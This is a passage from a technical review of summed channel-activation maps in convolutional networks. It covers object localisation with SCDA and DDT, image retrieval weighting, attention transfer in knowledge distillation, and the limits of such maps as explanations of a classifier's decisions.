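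The same concern applies to SCDA itself. In *Aggregating Deep Convolutional Features for Image Retrieval*, Babenko and Lempitsky (2015) point out that most image search collections show the object of interest near the centre. When they gave central cells more weight regardless of the picture's content, their search score rose from 0.589 to 0.657 on photographs of Oxford buildings but fell slightly on a collection of holiday pictures. A fixed box in the middle of the frame would presumably find quite a few birds and cars too. Wei and colleagues did not include one in their comparison, so we can't tell how much of the 76.79% or 90.96% such a box would achieve.

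### How tight the boxes are

A ratio of 50% is lenient. A box that contains the whole object can be almost twice the size of the true box and still pass. Another of Wei and colleagues' experiments gives some idea of how much this matters. They fed VGG-16 the whole photograph, then only the part inside SCDA's box, then only the part inside the true box, and each time used the output of a fully connected layer to search for pictures of the same variety. The scores below are roughly the percentage of searches whose first result was right:

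| Photographs | Whole picture | SCDA's box | True box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 39.90 | 45.24 | 47.55 |
| Dogs | 66.51 | 68.78 | 70.41 |
| Aircraft | 28.98 | 30.42 | 34.80 |
| Cars | 19.52 | 22.27 | 30.02 |

Wei and colleagues take these results as support for their boxes because the scores are only slightly below those for the true boxes. That seems fair for birds and dogs, because SCDA's boxes give 70% and 58%, respectively, of the improvement that the true boxes give. For aircraft and cars, they give only about a quarter of it, even though over 90% of the boxes counted as correct. Many of those boxes may be too loose, or may cut off a tail or a bumper that identifies the model. A box with either problem still counts as correct if its overlap ratio with the true box is above 50%.

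### One main object per picture

The four collections mostly show one prominent object per photograph. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Unsupervised Object Discovery and Co-Localization by Deep Descriptor Transforming*, note that SCDA assumes this. They tested it with VGG-19 on PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of everyday scenes that often contain several kinds of object. SCDA's boxes were correct for 29.5% of the pictures on average over 20 categories, with rates of 54.4% for aeroplanes, 7.7% for people and 2.8% for bottles. On a collection of aeroplanes, cars and horses with only one object per picture, SCDA's boxes were correct for 83.20% of the pictures.

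The low VOC score is partly due to the scoring method, which counted a box as correct only if it matched an object of the category being tested. In one picture from the dining table category, SCDA marked a person. This counted as a mistake, though the map may well have been right about where the layer responded most. In a street scene, SCDA marked a bicycle, a person and a signboard together. The sum cannot favour the bicycle because it isn't computed for any particular class.

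Their alternative, Deep Descriptor Transforming (DDT), uses a whole set of pictures that contain the same kind of object. It calculates

$$P(i,j) = \sum_k \xi_k\,\bigl(A_k(i,j) - \bar{A}_k\bigr)$$

and marks the cells where $P$ is above zero. $\bar{A}_k$ is channel $k$'s average over all the pictures in the set. The weights $\xi_k$ come from principal component analysis, which finds the combination of channels that varies most from cell to cell across the set. The rest of the procedure is the same as SCDA's: keep the largest region and draw a box around it.

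SCDA's threshold fits the same formula. The mean of a sum is the sum of the means, so $S(i,j) > \bar{S}$ is the same test as $P(i,j) > 0$ with every weight set to 1 and $\bar{A}_k$ calculated from the one picture. Unless $S$ is the same in every cell, at least one cell must be above the mean, so SCDA will find an "object" even in a photograph of an empty sky. DDT averages over a set of pictures, so every cell of a picture that lacks the common object can fall below zero, and DDT can then return no object.

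Subtracting the mean also removes the strength of the response, much as min-max scaling does. For example, SCDA marks only the first cell when the sums are 6, 2, 3 and 1 (mean 3), and also when they are nearly equal, at 105, 101, 102 and 100 (mean 102).

DDT was correct for 46.9% of the VOC 2007 pictures. Its lead over SCDA was larger for six categories outside the 1,000 that VGG-19 had learned, including rakes and wheelchairs. DDT averaged 69.1% on these six and SCDA 37.8%. Many of the rake and wheelchair pictures also contain people. However, DDT needs pictures that someone has already sorted by category, which is a kind of label, while SCDA can work from a single photograph of anything.

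### Why a good box is not evidence about the decision

The localisation results support the response claim and, to some extent, the cause claim. A single overlay can't rule out that the layer is responding to the background, but if strong cells fall on the bird in thousands of photographs with different backgrounds, the layer is probably responding to the bird's pixels.

These localization results are no evidence that the summed map shows which regions a classifier's decision depends on, because SCDA never uses the class scores. The ground-truth boxes show where people think the object is, and a classifier may use only part of the object, or something outside it.

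A map that described the decision accurately might even score worse. Zhang, Cao and Wu (2020), in *Rethinking the Route Towards Weakly Supervised Object Localization*, argue that locating an object and classifying it are separate tasks, because a classification model often focuses on the object's most distinctive part. If a network recognises a bird by its beak, a map highlighting only the beak would fail the 50% test, while one highlighting the whole bird would pass.

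Their own comparison fits this argument. With VGG-16 and the CUB birds, DDT found the object in 84.55% of the pictures, while a standard method that weights channels by class found it in 57.96%. On ImageNet the two were close, at 61.41% and 59.00%. The network also mattered a great deal, as DDT's score on the birds fell to 51.80% with Inception v3. So a good result for VGG-16 does not guarantee that adding or reweighting channels will work as well in another network.

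### Using the map as weights for image search

SCDA requires a boundary between object and background. CroW (cross-dimensional weighting), an image search method by Kalantidis and colleagues, avoids this by using the summed map as weights. It multiplies all the activations in a cell by that cell's rescaled sum, so cells with a weak response still count, but less. It then adds up each channel over all positions, which gives 512 numbers that describe the picture.

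CroW also gives extra weight to channels that are active in few cells, because a rare feature may help identify a building. Using both kinds of weights raised the search score on the Paris photographs from 0.786 to 0.797, and from 0.699 to 0.746 when the list was compressed from 512 numbers to 128. These gains come from the summed map and the channel weights together, so the map's own contribution may be smaller.

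SCDA's search results better isolate the effect of the summed map. Wei and colleagues compared two lists of 1,024 numbers, one built from all cells and the other only from the cells SCDA kept. Using the summed map to select cells raised the score by only a few points in each collection, from 57.54 to 59.72 for birds, from 69.98 to 74.86 for dogs, from 47.37 to 53.26 for aircraft and from 34.88 to 38.24 for cars.

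They also report that SCDA scored higher than CroW on birds (59.72 to 53.45) but lower on cars (38.24 to 44.92). We can't tell from these scores whether a mask or weights work better, because CroW's list was shorter and was normalised differently.

Babenko and Lempitsky provide independent evidence that strongly activated cells are informative. They built descriptions of the Oxford buildings from only 1% of the cells. Choosing the cells whose activations had the largest L2 norm gave a search score of 0.34, compared with 0.09 for cells chosen at random. The L2 norm favours cells with a few very active channels more than the plain sum does. For example, a cell with activations (0, 4, 0, 5) and one with (3, 2, 2, 2) both sum to 9, but their norms are 6.4 and 4.6.

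Siméoni, Iscen and colleagues (2017), in *Unsupervised object discovery for instance recognition*, moved CroW's channel weights into the map itself:

$$F(i,j) = \sum_k b_k A_k(i,j), \qquad b_k = \log\frac{\sum_m (q_m + \epsilon)}{q_k + \epsilon}$$

Here $q_k$ is the share of cells in which channel $k$ is active, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Suppose a layer has 512 channels that are active in 20% of the cells on average. A channel active in half of the cells gets a weight of about 5.3, and one active in 5% of them gets about 7.6. The rarer channel's weight is only about 43% larger, so the map is still fairly close to a plain sum.

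This map did not separate the object from clutter. In a photograph of Magdalen Tower in Oxford, their program found four regions on the building and six on background objects. They write that such a map alone does not make clear which object matters. Like DDT, their method uses other pictures to solve this. It compares regions across the whole collection and favours those that resemble many others.

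They tested both maps on a difficult collection of small objects in cluttered scenes. Regions spread evenly over the picture gave a search score of 47.7, regions from the single-picture map gave 48.4, and regions from the map that used the whole collection gave 50.1. The single-picture map was hardly better than spreading regions evenly, which ignores the picture's content. In scenes like these, summing the channels, even with weights for rare ones, seems to be a poor guide to which object a person would search for.

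### Newer maps, same box

Since about 2021, much of the research on finding objects without labels has used vision transformers trained on unlabelled pictures. *Unsupervised Object Localization in the Era of Self-Supervised ViTs* (Siméoni, Zablocki and colleagues, 2023) surveys this work and attributes much of the progress to training on very large unlabelled collections, and to the fact that transformers relate patches across the whole picture. On VOC 2007, the survey lists 61.9% correct boxes for a method called LOST, 68.8% for its successor TokenCut and over 75% for the best methods. LOST and TokenCut both find the object by comparing the features of different patches.

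These figures are not directly comparable with SCDA's 29.5%, because a box now counts as correct if it matches any labelled object. In the dining table picture, a good box around the person would count. The original LOST paper, *Localizing Objects with Self-Supervised Transformers and no Labels* (2021), compares networks under a single scoring system. LOST scored only 42.0% with features from a VGG-16 trained with labels, so the change of network accounts for a good part of the improvement.

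The same paper includes a baseline very similar to SCDA. It uses a transformer's attention map, which shows how strongly the network's summary of the picture draws on each patch. The baseline marks the highest 60% of the map's values and puts a box around the largest connected region. LOST beat this baseline by 8 to 17 points. *Self-Supervised Transformers for Unsupervised Object Discovery using Normalized Cut* (2022), the TokenCut paper, reports a further gain of 6.9 points on VOC 2007 and 8.1 on two other collections.

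Recent papers still apply SCDA's last steps to other maps. *Region-CAM* (2025) marks values above 35% of the maximum in a class-weighted map and draws the tightest box around the largest region, which it describes as common practice. *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs* (2026) multiplies a class map by a second map from a network that receives no further training, and marks values in the upper half of the product's range. Like SCDA's map, the second map doesn't depend on the class, but it isn't a plain sum of channels.

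The choice of threshold remains a weak point. *A multi-weight self-matching visual explanation for cnns on sar images* (2025) applies the same box rule to radar pictures. In one example, a threshold of 45% of the maximum worked well, while 30% included too much background and higher values cut off part of the object. The best value varied between pictures, so the paper suggests adjusting the threshold for each one. SCDA's threshold, the mean, does adjust, but it depends on how much of the picture the object fills, which is not known in advance.

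## Matching the maps of two networks

A summed map can also serve as a training target. In a method they call attention transfer, Zagoruyko and Komodakis trained small networks to reproduce the maps of larger ones, which reduced the small networks' errors. The method compares the two networks' maps cell by cell, so it needs no boxes or threshold.

Attention transfer is a form of knowledge distillation, in which a small "student" network learns from a large, already trained "teacher". The aim is a network small enough to run on a phone or a drone. In standard distillation, the student learns to match the teacher's class probabilities as well as the correct labels. For a photograph of a wolf, the teacher may give "husky" a probability of 0.1 and "teapot" almost none, which is more information than the label alone provides. The maps might add information about where the wolf is, which the probabilities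 don't include.

### Sums, powers and maxima

Zagoruyko and Komodakis assume that the absolute value of a unit's activation "can be used as an indication about the importance of that neuron" for the image in question. They acknowledge that this is an assumption. If it holds, some statistic of the absolute values in a cell should indicate how important the cell is, and they define three:

$$F_{\text{sum}} = \sum_k |A_k|, \qquad F^p_{\text{sum}} = \sum_k |A_k|^p, \qquad F^p_{\max} = \max_k |A_k|^p$$

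The power $p$ is greater than 1 in these definitions, although they also try the maximum with $p = 1$. For the three-channel example used earlier for the overlay, $p = 2$ gives

$$F_{\text{sum}} = \begin{bmatrix}6&2\\3&1\end{bmatrix}, \qquad F^2_{\text{sum}} = \begin{bmatrix}20&2\\9&1\end{bmatrix}, \qquad F^2_{\max} = \begin{bmatrix}16&1\\9&1\end{bmatrix}$$

The top left cell has activations 4, 2 and 0, so its plain sum is 6, its sum of squares is 16 + 4 = 20, and its maximum squared activation is 16. Squaring makes the strongest cell stand out more. The top right cell has a third of the top left cell's value in the plain sum, a tenth in the sum of squares, and less than a hundredth with $p = 4$. The maximum depends only on the strongest channel, so it is the same for the top right cell, where two channels have an activation of 1, and the bottom right cell, where only one does.

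Squaring the activations before adding them can change which of two cells is brighter, whereas applying gamma correction to the finished map never does. For example, a cell with activations 5, 0, 0 and 0 has a lower sum than one with 2, 2, 2 and 2 (5 against 8) but a higher sum of squares (25 against 16). The sum of squares is the square of the L2 norm, so ranking cells by either gives the same order.

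### Layers with negative activations

After ReLU, $F_{\text{sum}}$ equals $S$. In a layer whose activations can be negative, a cell with +3 in one channel and −3 in another has a plain sum of zero, the same as a cell where no channel responded. The first cell's absolute values sum to 6, and its squares sum to 18.

Absolute values are only appropriate if the network passes negative values on to later layers. Recording a VGG-16 layer just before ReLU captures negative values such as −3, but the network replaces them with zero before any later layer receives them, so counting them as strong responses would be misleading. In one of Zagoruyko and Komodakis's experiments, negative values did reach later layers. A small network had no ReLU before its pooling layers, so they matched maps of the convolutional layers' outputs directly.

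Signed activations are much more common in newer designs. *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022) introduced ConvNeXt, a convolutional network that borrows many design choices from vision transformers. *ClaudesLens* (2024) lists the steps in each ConvNeXt block: a convolution applied to each channel separately, a normalisation, a 1 by 1 convolution that quadruples the number of channels, the activation function GELU (a smoother version of ReLU), and another 1 by 1 convolution that restores the original number. The block then adds its input to the result. Its output can have either sign because GELU is the only activation function in the block, and a convolution and an addition follow it.

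ConvNeXt also has no max pooling. It shrinks the grid with 2 by 2 convolutions with stride 2, whose outputs can be negative too. A summed map of a ConvNeXt block or downsampling layer therefore needs absolute values or squares. Negative values can distort the plain sum even right after GELU. GELU's output never falls below about −0.17, but a thousand channels at −0.1 would cancel 100 units of positive response.

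The normalisation step can also spoil the map by removing differences in strength between cells. For each cell, ConvNeXt's LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the cell's activations and divides by their standard deviation. A cell with activations 5 and 1 (mean 3, standard deviation 2) becomes 1 and −1, and so does a cell ten times weaker, with 0.5 and 0.1. Every cell's plain sum is then 0 and its sum of squares equals the number of channels, so both maps are flat. The network next rescales each channel and adds a constant to it, which brings back some variation but not the cell's original strength. Recording the activations before the normalisation is safer.

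### The loss

Attention transfer adds a penalty for differing maps to the usual penalty for wrong labels, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{class}}$. For each pair of matched layers $j$, let $s_j$ and $t_j$ be the student's and the teacher's maps, written out as lists of numbers and each divided by its L2 norm. The student minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{AT} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{class}} + \frac{\beta}{2}\sum_j \left\| s_j - t_j \right\|_2$$

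where $\beta$ sets how much the maps count. Dividing by the norm removes a map's overall strength, and Zagoruyko and Komodakis report that this normalisation is important for successful training. Suppose the teacher's map is the sum of squares from the example, (20, 2, 9, 1). A student with (40, 4, 18, 2) has a distance of zero from it. A student with the same value in every cell has a normalised map of (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), the teacher's is about (0.91, 0.09, 0.41, 0.05), and the distance is 0.74. The largest possible distance is $\sqrt{2}$, or 1.41, for two maps with no active cell in common.

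The student and teacher can have different numbers of channels, because summing over the channels leaves one map per network. They can also have different features. If a teacher channel responds to wheels and a student channel responds to hubcaps, the two can produce practically the same map. The maps do have to be on the same size grid, but if they aren't, one can be enlarged or shrunk by interpolation.

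### How much the students improved

The main tests used CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 by 32 pixel photographs in ten classes, of which 10,000 are for testing. Zagoruyko and Komodakis used the sum of squares and compared it with two alternatives, matching the full activations and matching the class probabilities. The figures are error rates in per cent, each the median of five runs:

| Student and teacher (weights in millions) | Student alone | Maps | Full activations | Probabilities | Maps and probabilities | Teacher |
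|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network-in-Network, 0.2 and 1 | 9.38 | 8.93 | 9.05 | 8.55 | 8.33 | 7.28 |
| ResNet, 0.2 and 0.7, same depth | 8.77 | 7.93 | 8.51 | 7.41 | 7.51 | 6.31 |
| ResNet, 0.2 and 0.6, deeper teacher | 8.77 | 8.25 | 8.62 | 8.39 | 8.01 | 6.58 |
| ResNet, 0.7 and 2.2, deeper teacher | 6.31 | 5.85 | 6.24 | 6.08 | 5.71 | 5.23 |

In the same-depth pair, matching maps lowered the error from 8.77% to 7.93%, or 84 fewer mistakes on the test set. This closed about a third of the gap to the teacher. Matching the full activations lowered the error only to 8.51%, and it also did worse than matching maps in the other three pairs. This is a little surprising, since the full activations contain everything in the map. Perhaps a small network can respond in the same places as a large one but lacks the capacity to reproduce all of its features.

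Matching maps gave a lower error than matching probabilities in two pairs and a higher error in the other two. Matching both gave the lowest error in three pairs, but in the same-depth pair, adding maps to probabilities raised the error from 7.41% to 7.51%.

The choice of map made little difference to the error. For the same-depth pair, the error was 7.99% with the plain sum, 7.93% with squares, 8.09% with fourth powers and 8.08% with the maximum. The best and worst results differ by only 16 test pictures, so the plain sum seems to be about as good a target as the others. Matching a single group of layers gave an error of 8.11%, 7.96% or 7.97%, depending on the group, compared with 7.93% for matching all three.

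In two further tests, Zagoruyko and Komodakis took a student and teacher already trained on ImageNet and trained them further on the CUB birds and on photographs of indoor scenes. According to their table, matching maps lowered the student's error on the birds from 28.5% to 27%, as did matching probabilities. On the indoor scenes, matching maps lowered the error from 28.2% to 27.1%, while matching probabilities lowered it to 28.1%. The paper's text swaps the results for birds and indoor scenes, and it suggests that maps help more with fine distinctions such as those between bird species. If the table is right, the results don't support that suggestion.

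On ImageNet itself, matching maps in two groups of layers lowered the top-1 error of ResNet-18 (how often its highest-scoring class is wrong) from 30.4% to 29.3%. The teacher, ResNet-34, had an error of 26.1%, so matching the maps closed about a quarter of the gap. Zagoruyko and Komodakis had not tuned the settings for ImageNet. Their attempts to match the teacher's output probabilities on ImageNet did not work.

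### Later tests of the method

Standard distillation takes little computation, so it matters whether maps improve a student that already learns from the teacher's probabilities. Balachandran and Prashant (2026) tested this on the 100-class CIFAR-100 dataset in *A Controlled Study of Feature-Based Knowledge Distillation Across Student Designs*. They trained each student with and without the maps, from the same random starting point. For five small ResNets, adding the maps lowered accuracy by 0.25 percentage points on average over 15 pairs of runs. For MobileNetV2, a network designed for phones, it raised accuracy by 0.62 points over three pairs. They had expected larger students to benefit more, but found no clear relationship with size.

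They do not credit MobileNetV2's design for its gain, because the effect of the weight $\beta$ also differed between students. At the usual setting of 1,000, the map penalty initially pulled on the smallest ResNet 11.8 times as strongly as the rest of the loss did, compared with 5.2 times for MobileNetV2. Raising $\beta$ to 10,000 lowered the smallest ResNet's accuracy by 6.78 points, while at 10 the maps made little difference to accuracy. Attention transfer may therefore sometimes fail because $\beta$ is badly chosen, though in their tests lowering it did not produce a reliable gain.

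Matching full activations did worse than matching probabilities alone in all 15 of the study's comparisons. This agrees with the older finding that the summed map is a better target than the full activations. The study used one teacher and 32 by 32 pixel images, so the result may not hold on ImageNet.

*Model compression using knowledge distillation with integrated gradients* (2025) is more favourable, reporting statistically significant improvements from attention transfer when shrinking MobileNetV2 to about a quarter of its size on CIFAR-10. However, its simulation of 60 runs per configuration tests the maps only in combination with two other methods. Together, these results suggest that matching maps often helps a student that would otherwise learn from labels alone, but that its benefit on top of standard distillation is small and depends on the network.

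### Comparing networks by eye

Zagoruyko and Komodakis also plotted maps for three ImageNet networks that they had not trained to match: Network-in-Network (62% accuracy), ResNet-34 (73%) and ResNet-101 (77.3%). They report that the more accurate networks had peaks where the weaker ones had none, and that their activations tended to correlate better with the position of the predicted object. The most distinctive regions, such as a wolf's face, had high values, and details of shape disappeared as $p$ increased.

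These observations are qualitative. The paper prints example maps but gives no correlation figures, either for these networks or for the different layers of the face recognition network. The three ImageNet networks also differ in depth and design, so the extra peaks may be related to those differences rather than to accuracy. The researchers made a better comparison, between networks of identical design that reached different accuracies, but published no measurements from it.

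The distance in the loss function would be a reasonable measure of how similar two networks' maps are. One could calculate it between their maps of the same photograph, for a few thousand photographs, and compare it with the distance between their maps of different photographs. This comparison matters because most photographs have their subject near the middle, so the networks' maps would look somewhat alike even for different photographs.

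### The word "attention"

Zagoruyko and Komodakis take the word "attention" from human vision and define it as a set of maps of the areas on which a network focuses most "for taking its output decision". Their definition is about the decision, but all three of their formulas measure only the response. Using the maps to explain the decision therefore assumes that large activations are important ones, which can be false. An activation of 5 adds only 0.05 to a unit in the next layer if the weight between them is 0.01, while an activation of 1 with a weight of 2 adds 2. Readers easily forget this assumption when the maps are called "attention". *Model compression using knowledge distillation with integrated gradients*, for example, describes such maps as giving insights into the model's "reasoning process".

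In most of machine learning, attention means a step inside the network that sets how much each part of its input counts. Some networks use the channel sum this way. In *Parameter-Free Spatial Attention Network for Person Re-Identification*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2018) add up the channels at each cell, apply a softmax across the cells, and multiply each cell's activations by the result. With the sums 6, 2, 3 and 1, the top left cell would get 93% of the total weight. Their main network has this step only on side branches that are removed after training. In *Parameter-Free Average Attention Improves Convolutional Neural Network Performance (Almost) Free of Charge*, Koerber (2022) keeps a similar step permanently. His module multiplies each cell's average by each channel's average and scales the activations by the result. Adding it to a 110-layer ResNet lowered its CIFAR-10 error from 6.37%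 to 5.57%.

In Koerber's network, a cell's average directly changes what later layers receive. The maps in attention transfer don't feed into later layers, so removing the code that computes them from a trained student leaves its predictions unchanged.

In vision transformers, attention is the set of weights that determines how much each patch of the image draws on every other patch. For these networks, "attention transfer" means copying those weights from a teacher to a student or training the student to reproduce them. Qin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Transfer Is Not Universally Effective for Vision Transformers*, tried this with 20 teachers from 11 families of networks. With four of the families, students did up to 5.1 percentage points worse than students trained without transfer. Adding certain parts of the teacher's architecture to the student reversed the failure in all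 four. How well a teacher's attention located objects did not predict whether the transfer would work. These results show that a student may reproduce a pattern without being able to use it, but they aren't evidence for or against summed maps, which are a different quantity.

The comparison with human attention can be tested. Lai, Khan and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding More about Human and Machine Attention in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how well several kinds of map, including the sum of squared activations, matched recordings of where people looked. Their score corrects for people's tendency to look at the centre, and 0.5 is chance. For three networks trained to outline the most noticeable object in a photograph, the squared-sum maps scored between 0.64 and 0.73 on the larger of two collections, while the recorded gaze itself scored between 0.86 and 0.90. The maps therefore partly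 matched human gaze. For networks that recognise actions in videos, Lai and colleagues concluded that agreement with human gaze was not the key to getting the answer right.

### What better training is evidence of

The CIFAR-10 and ImageNet results make it quite likely that the teacher's maps contain usable information about the teacher, and that this is why a student improves by matching them. Some of the improvement may come from the extra constraint itself, though. In another experiment by Zagoruyko and Komodakis, penalising a small network for responding differently to a photograph and its mirror image lowered its error from 13.5% to 11.8% without any teacher. Training a student on maps that belong to the wrong photographs would separate the two explanations, but the paper reports no such test.

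The same experiment also tested a map more closely related to the network's output, the gradient of the loss with respect to each input pixel. Students that matched the teacher's gradients had an error of 12.1%, and students that matched activation maps had 11.2%. These are single runs, and the activation maps came from a different teacher, so the difference may not mean much. Still, if a map's value for training depended on how well it explained the teacher's decisions, one would expect the gradients to do better.

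A map can help a student even if it doesn't show why the teacher gave its answer. Suppose the teacher recognises a wolf from its face alone, while the layer also responds to its body. The map will be bright over the body, which played no part in the teacher's answer, but learning to respond to the whole wolf may well help the student. The improvement is also an average over thousands of pictures, so it can't establish what mattered in any one of them.

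Balachandran and Prashant measured how closely their students' maps matched the teacher's. On a few selected pictures, the mismatch was about 32 times smaller for a student trained on maps and probabilities than for one trained on probabilities alone. The first student's maps were also closer to the teacher's on all 2,025 test pictures that every network in the comparison had classified correctly. But its accuracy, averaged over three runs, was 0.24 points lower than the other student's.

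## What summing hides in GoogLeNet

A summed map doesn't record which channels responded, so attention transfer can match two networks with different features. Losing that information is a serious problem for someone who wants to know what a layer detected in a photograph. The map may be equally bright on a dog's ear and on the grass beside it, even though different channels were active in the two places.

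Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues (2018) addressed this in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* with activation grids, in which each cell holds a small synthetic picture of what that cell's activations represent. They used GoogLeNet, which won the ImageNet classification contest in 2014, because its channels seemed unusually meaningful to people. Grids from other networks may be harder to read.

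### Drawing what a cell represents

A program runs the photograph through the network to a chosen layer and treats each cell's activations as a vector, $v$. It then starts from a random image and adjusts the pixels in many small steps to make that image's activations, $h$, as large as possible in the direction of $v$. The simplest score is the dot product, $h \cdot v = \sum_k h_k v_k$.

A high dot product doesn't guarantee that the two vectors point the same way. If $v$ is (6, 0, 0), an image with activations (10, 10, 0) scores 60, while one with (8, 0, 0) scores only 48 despite pointing in exactly the right direction. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019), a later article that builds on these grids, multiplies the dot product by a power of the cosine of the angle between the vectors:

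$$\frac{(h \cdot v)^{n+1}}{(\|h\|\,\|v\|)^n}$$

The cosines in the example are 0.71 and 1. With $n = 1$ the scores become 42 and 48, so the image that matches the direction gets the higher one.

*Activation Grids*, a program that accompanies the 2018 article, does this for a photograph of a dog and a cat. At layer mixed4d, it draws 196 pictures, one for each cell of the grid. Olah and colleagues also drew pictures for single channels, and many resembled a "floppy ear", a "dog snout" or "fur". As with VGG-16's channels, the pictures show edges in early layers and parts of objects in later ones.

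If the program draws every cell independently, some dog snouts face left and others right, which is distracting. An improved version lets cells with similar activations share part of their picture. Each picture also has a part of its own, so it could still turn into any image. The pictures are easier to look at, but some of their resemblance now comes from the drawing method.

The pictures depend on the direction of $v$, not its length. Doubling every activation in a cell doubles the score of every candidate image, so the same image still scores highest. Olah and colleagues therefore scale each picture's area by the length of the cell's vector. The viewer can then see both what the layer responded to and how strongly, whereas a summed map shows only a measure of strength.

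### Equal sums from different activations

Here are the sums and lengths of four cells in a layer with three channels:

| Activations | Sum | Euclidean length |
|---|---|---|
| (6, 0, 0) | 6 | 6 |
| (0, 0, 6) | 6 | 6 |
| (2, 2, 2) | 6 | 3.5 |
| (4, 4, 2) | 10 | 6 |

If the first channel responds to ears and the third to grass, cells with activations (6, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 6) represent different things. They have the same brightness in the overlay because any two cells whose activations have the same sum look the same. A cell in VGG-16's last pooling layer has 512 activations, which can vary in 511 independent directions without changing the sum.

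Shuffling the activations within each cell, in a different order for each cell, would leave the summed map unchanged. But the fully connected layers would receive scrambled input, and the prediction would almost certainly change.

The Euclidean length, which Olah and colleagues use for the size of their pictures, is the same as the L2 norm, so it does distinguish (6, 0, 0) from (2, 2, 2). For non-negative activations in $C$ channels,

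$$\|a\| \;\le\; \sum_k a_k \;\le\; \sqrt{C}\,\|a\|$$

With 512 channels, two cells of equal length can therefore have sums that differ by a factor of up to 22.6. But length doesn't distinguish the ear from the grass either, so a grid sized by length wouldn't show that difference without the pictures.

### Channels on different scales

The sum weights every channel equally, but some channels have much larger typical values than others. Suppose one channel averages 40 and two others average 0.5. A cell on the ear with activations (40, 2, 2) sums to 44, and a cell on the grass with (50, 0, 0) sums to 50, so the grass is brighter. Dividing each channel by its average gives (1, 4, 4) and (1.25, 0, 0). The sums are now 9 and 1.25, so the ear is much brighter.

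A channel's scale is also partly arbitrary, because the next layer can compensate for it. *Learning Representations for Automatic Colorization* (2016) shows that if you multiply a ReLU layer's weights and biases by a positive number $m$ and divide the next layer's weights by $m$, all later activations stay the same. *Data-dependent Initializations of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2015) uses the same kind of correction and notes that it also works through pooling layers.

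Both papers rescale whole layers, which would not affect an overlay that divides by the maximum. But ReLU and max pooling treat each channel separately, so the same rescaling works on a single channel. Someone could multiply one channel of VGG-16 by 1,000 and divide the weights that the next layer applies to it by 1,000. The new network would give the same class scores for every image, but that channel would dominate the summed map wherever it was active. Two networks that always make the same decisions can therefore have very different summed maps, which is probably the most direct argument against reading a plain sum as a map of what matters to the classifier.

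Rescaling each channel by its average activation removes this particular problem, since both versions of the network would then give the same map. According to *A Powerful Generative Model Using Random Weights for the Deep Image Representation* (2016), Gatys and colleagues did this to VGG-19 in their work on generating textures, changing the weights so that each filter had a mean activation of 1 over images and positions.

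The drawback is that channels that are rarely active become very influential. If a channel has an activation of 2 in 1% of cells and 0 elsewhere, its mean is 0.02, so dividing by the mean turns each 2 into 100. In a channel with an activation of 2 everywhere, each 2 becomes 1. If the rare channel responds to beaks, the rescaled map may be more useful for finding birds, but if it responds to reflections, a single reflection may dominate the map.

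*Activation Atlases* whitens the activations, which removes the correlations between channels as well as the differences in scale. The article reports that whitening can improve the synthetic pictures, though it does not fully explain why. Whitened activations can be negative, so summing them would bring back the cancellation problem.

### Channels with mixed meanings

Plotting each channel separately avoids the loss from summing, but the channels may not have clear meanings. Wei and colleagues plotted a random sample of VGG-16 channels. Channel 464 marked a tail on one bird and a head on another, and channel 274 marked a German shepherd's head in one photograph but only a patch of background in a photograph of a cockapoo. These examples suggest that some channels lack a clear meaning, but channel 464 might be responding to something that the tail and the head have in common, such as a dark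 stripe. Its receptive field is also large enough that it may be responding to another part of the bird.

Even in a favourable network like GoogLeNet, channels and meanings don't generally match one to one. Olah and colleagues found some channels that respond to several unrelated things, such as cats and cars, and call them "poly-semantic". They also found several channels for floppy ears, which appear to differ in how droopy or long an ear they respond to most.

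*Neuron-based explanations of neural networks sacrifice completeness and interpretability* (Dey, Taylor and colleagues, 2025) compares single neurons in AlexNet, an older image classifier, with principal components, which are weighted combinations like the one DDT uses. In the first fully connected layer, 42 components accounted for 80% of the variance in the activations, while the same share required 2,782 single neurons. Principal components capture as much variance as possible by definition, so some gap was expected, but one this large means that the neurons' activations are highly correlated.

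The results of their other two tests are less one-sided. In most layers, removing the highest-variance components lowered AlexNet's accuracy more than removing the highest-variance neurons. They also showed 22 people two sequences of images for each component or neuron, one in order and one shuffled, and asked which was in order. On average, people did better with components in every layer, most clearly in the second convolutional layer and the first two fully connected ones.

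Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues ran a much larger study, with 481 participants, in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (2024). The models included VGG-16 and ResNet-50. Participants saw nine images that strongly activated a channel, or a learned combination of channels, and nine that did not. They then picked which of two new images belonged with the first nine. For VGG-16, they were right 77.1% of the time with single channels and 81.5% with combinations, compared with 76.2% and 85.1% for ResNet-50.

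In these tests Colin and colleagues tried to choose the contrasting images from similar categories, so that participants couldn't succeed just by noticing that nine pictures showed monkeys. They consider this control only partly successful. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, so single channels did fairly well, and for VGG-16 the combinations were only about four percentage points better.

A combination of channels isn't always better than a single channel. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) rotated the activations of AlexNet's fifth convolutional layer, which replaced its channels with random mixtures. The larger the rotation, the fewer distinct visual concepts matched individual channels. So AlexNet's channels are better units than random mixtures, but the results from Dey and from Colin suggest that well-chosen combinations are better still.

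### Grouping channels by matrix factorisation

Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) finds such combinations while keeping track of where they occur. Write the activations as a table $A$ with one row per cell and one column per channel. NMF approximates it as $A \approx ZD^\top$, where $Z$ lists how strongly each group is present in each cell and $D$ lists how much each channel belongs to each group. None of the entries can be negative. Here is a made-up layer with four cells, three channels and two groups, in which the match happens to be exact:

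$$\begin{bmatrix}4&2&0\\2&1&0\\0&0&3\\2&1&3\end{bmatrix} = \begin{bmatrix}2&0\\1&0\\0&1\\1&1\end{bmatrix}\begin{bmatrix}2&1&0\\0&0&3\end{bmatrix}$$

The sums of the four cells are 6, 3, 3 and 6. If the first group represents ears and the second grass, the first cell responds only to ears, while the fourth responds equally to ears and grass. A summed map gives both cells the same brightness, but the two columns of $Z$ show the difference.

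The summed map is the sum of the group maps. In this example, each group's channel weights add up to 3, so the summed map is three times the ear column plus three times the grass column.

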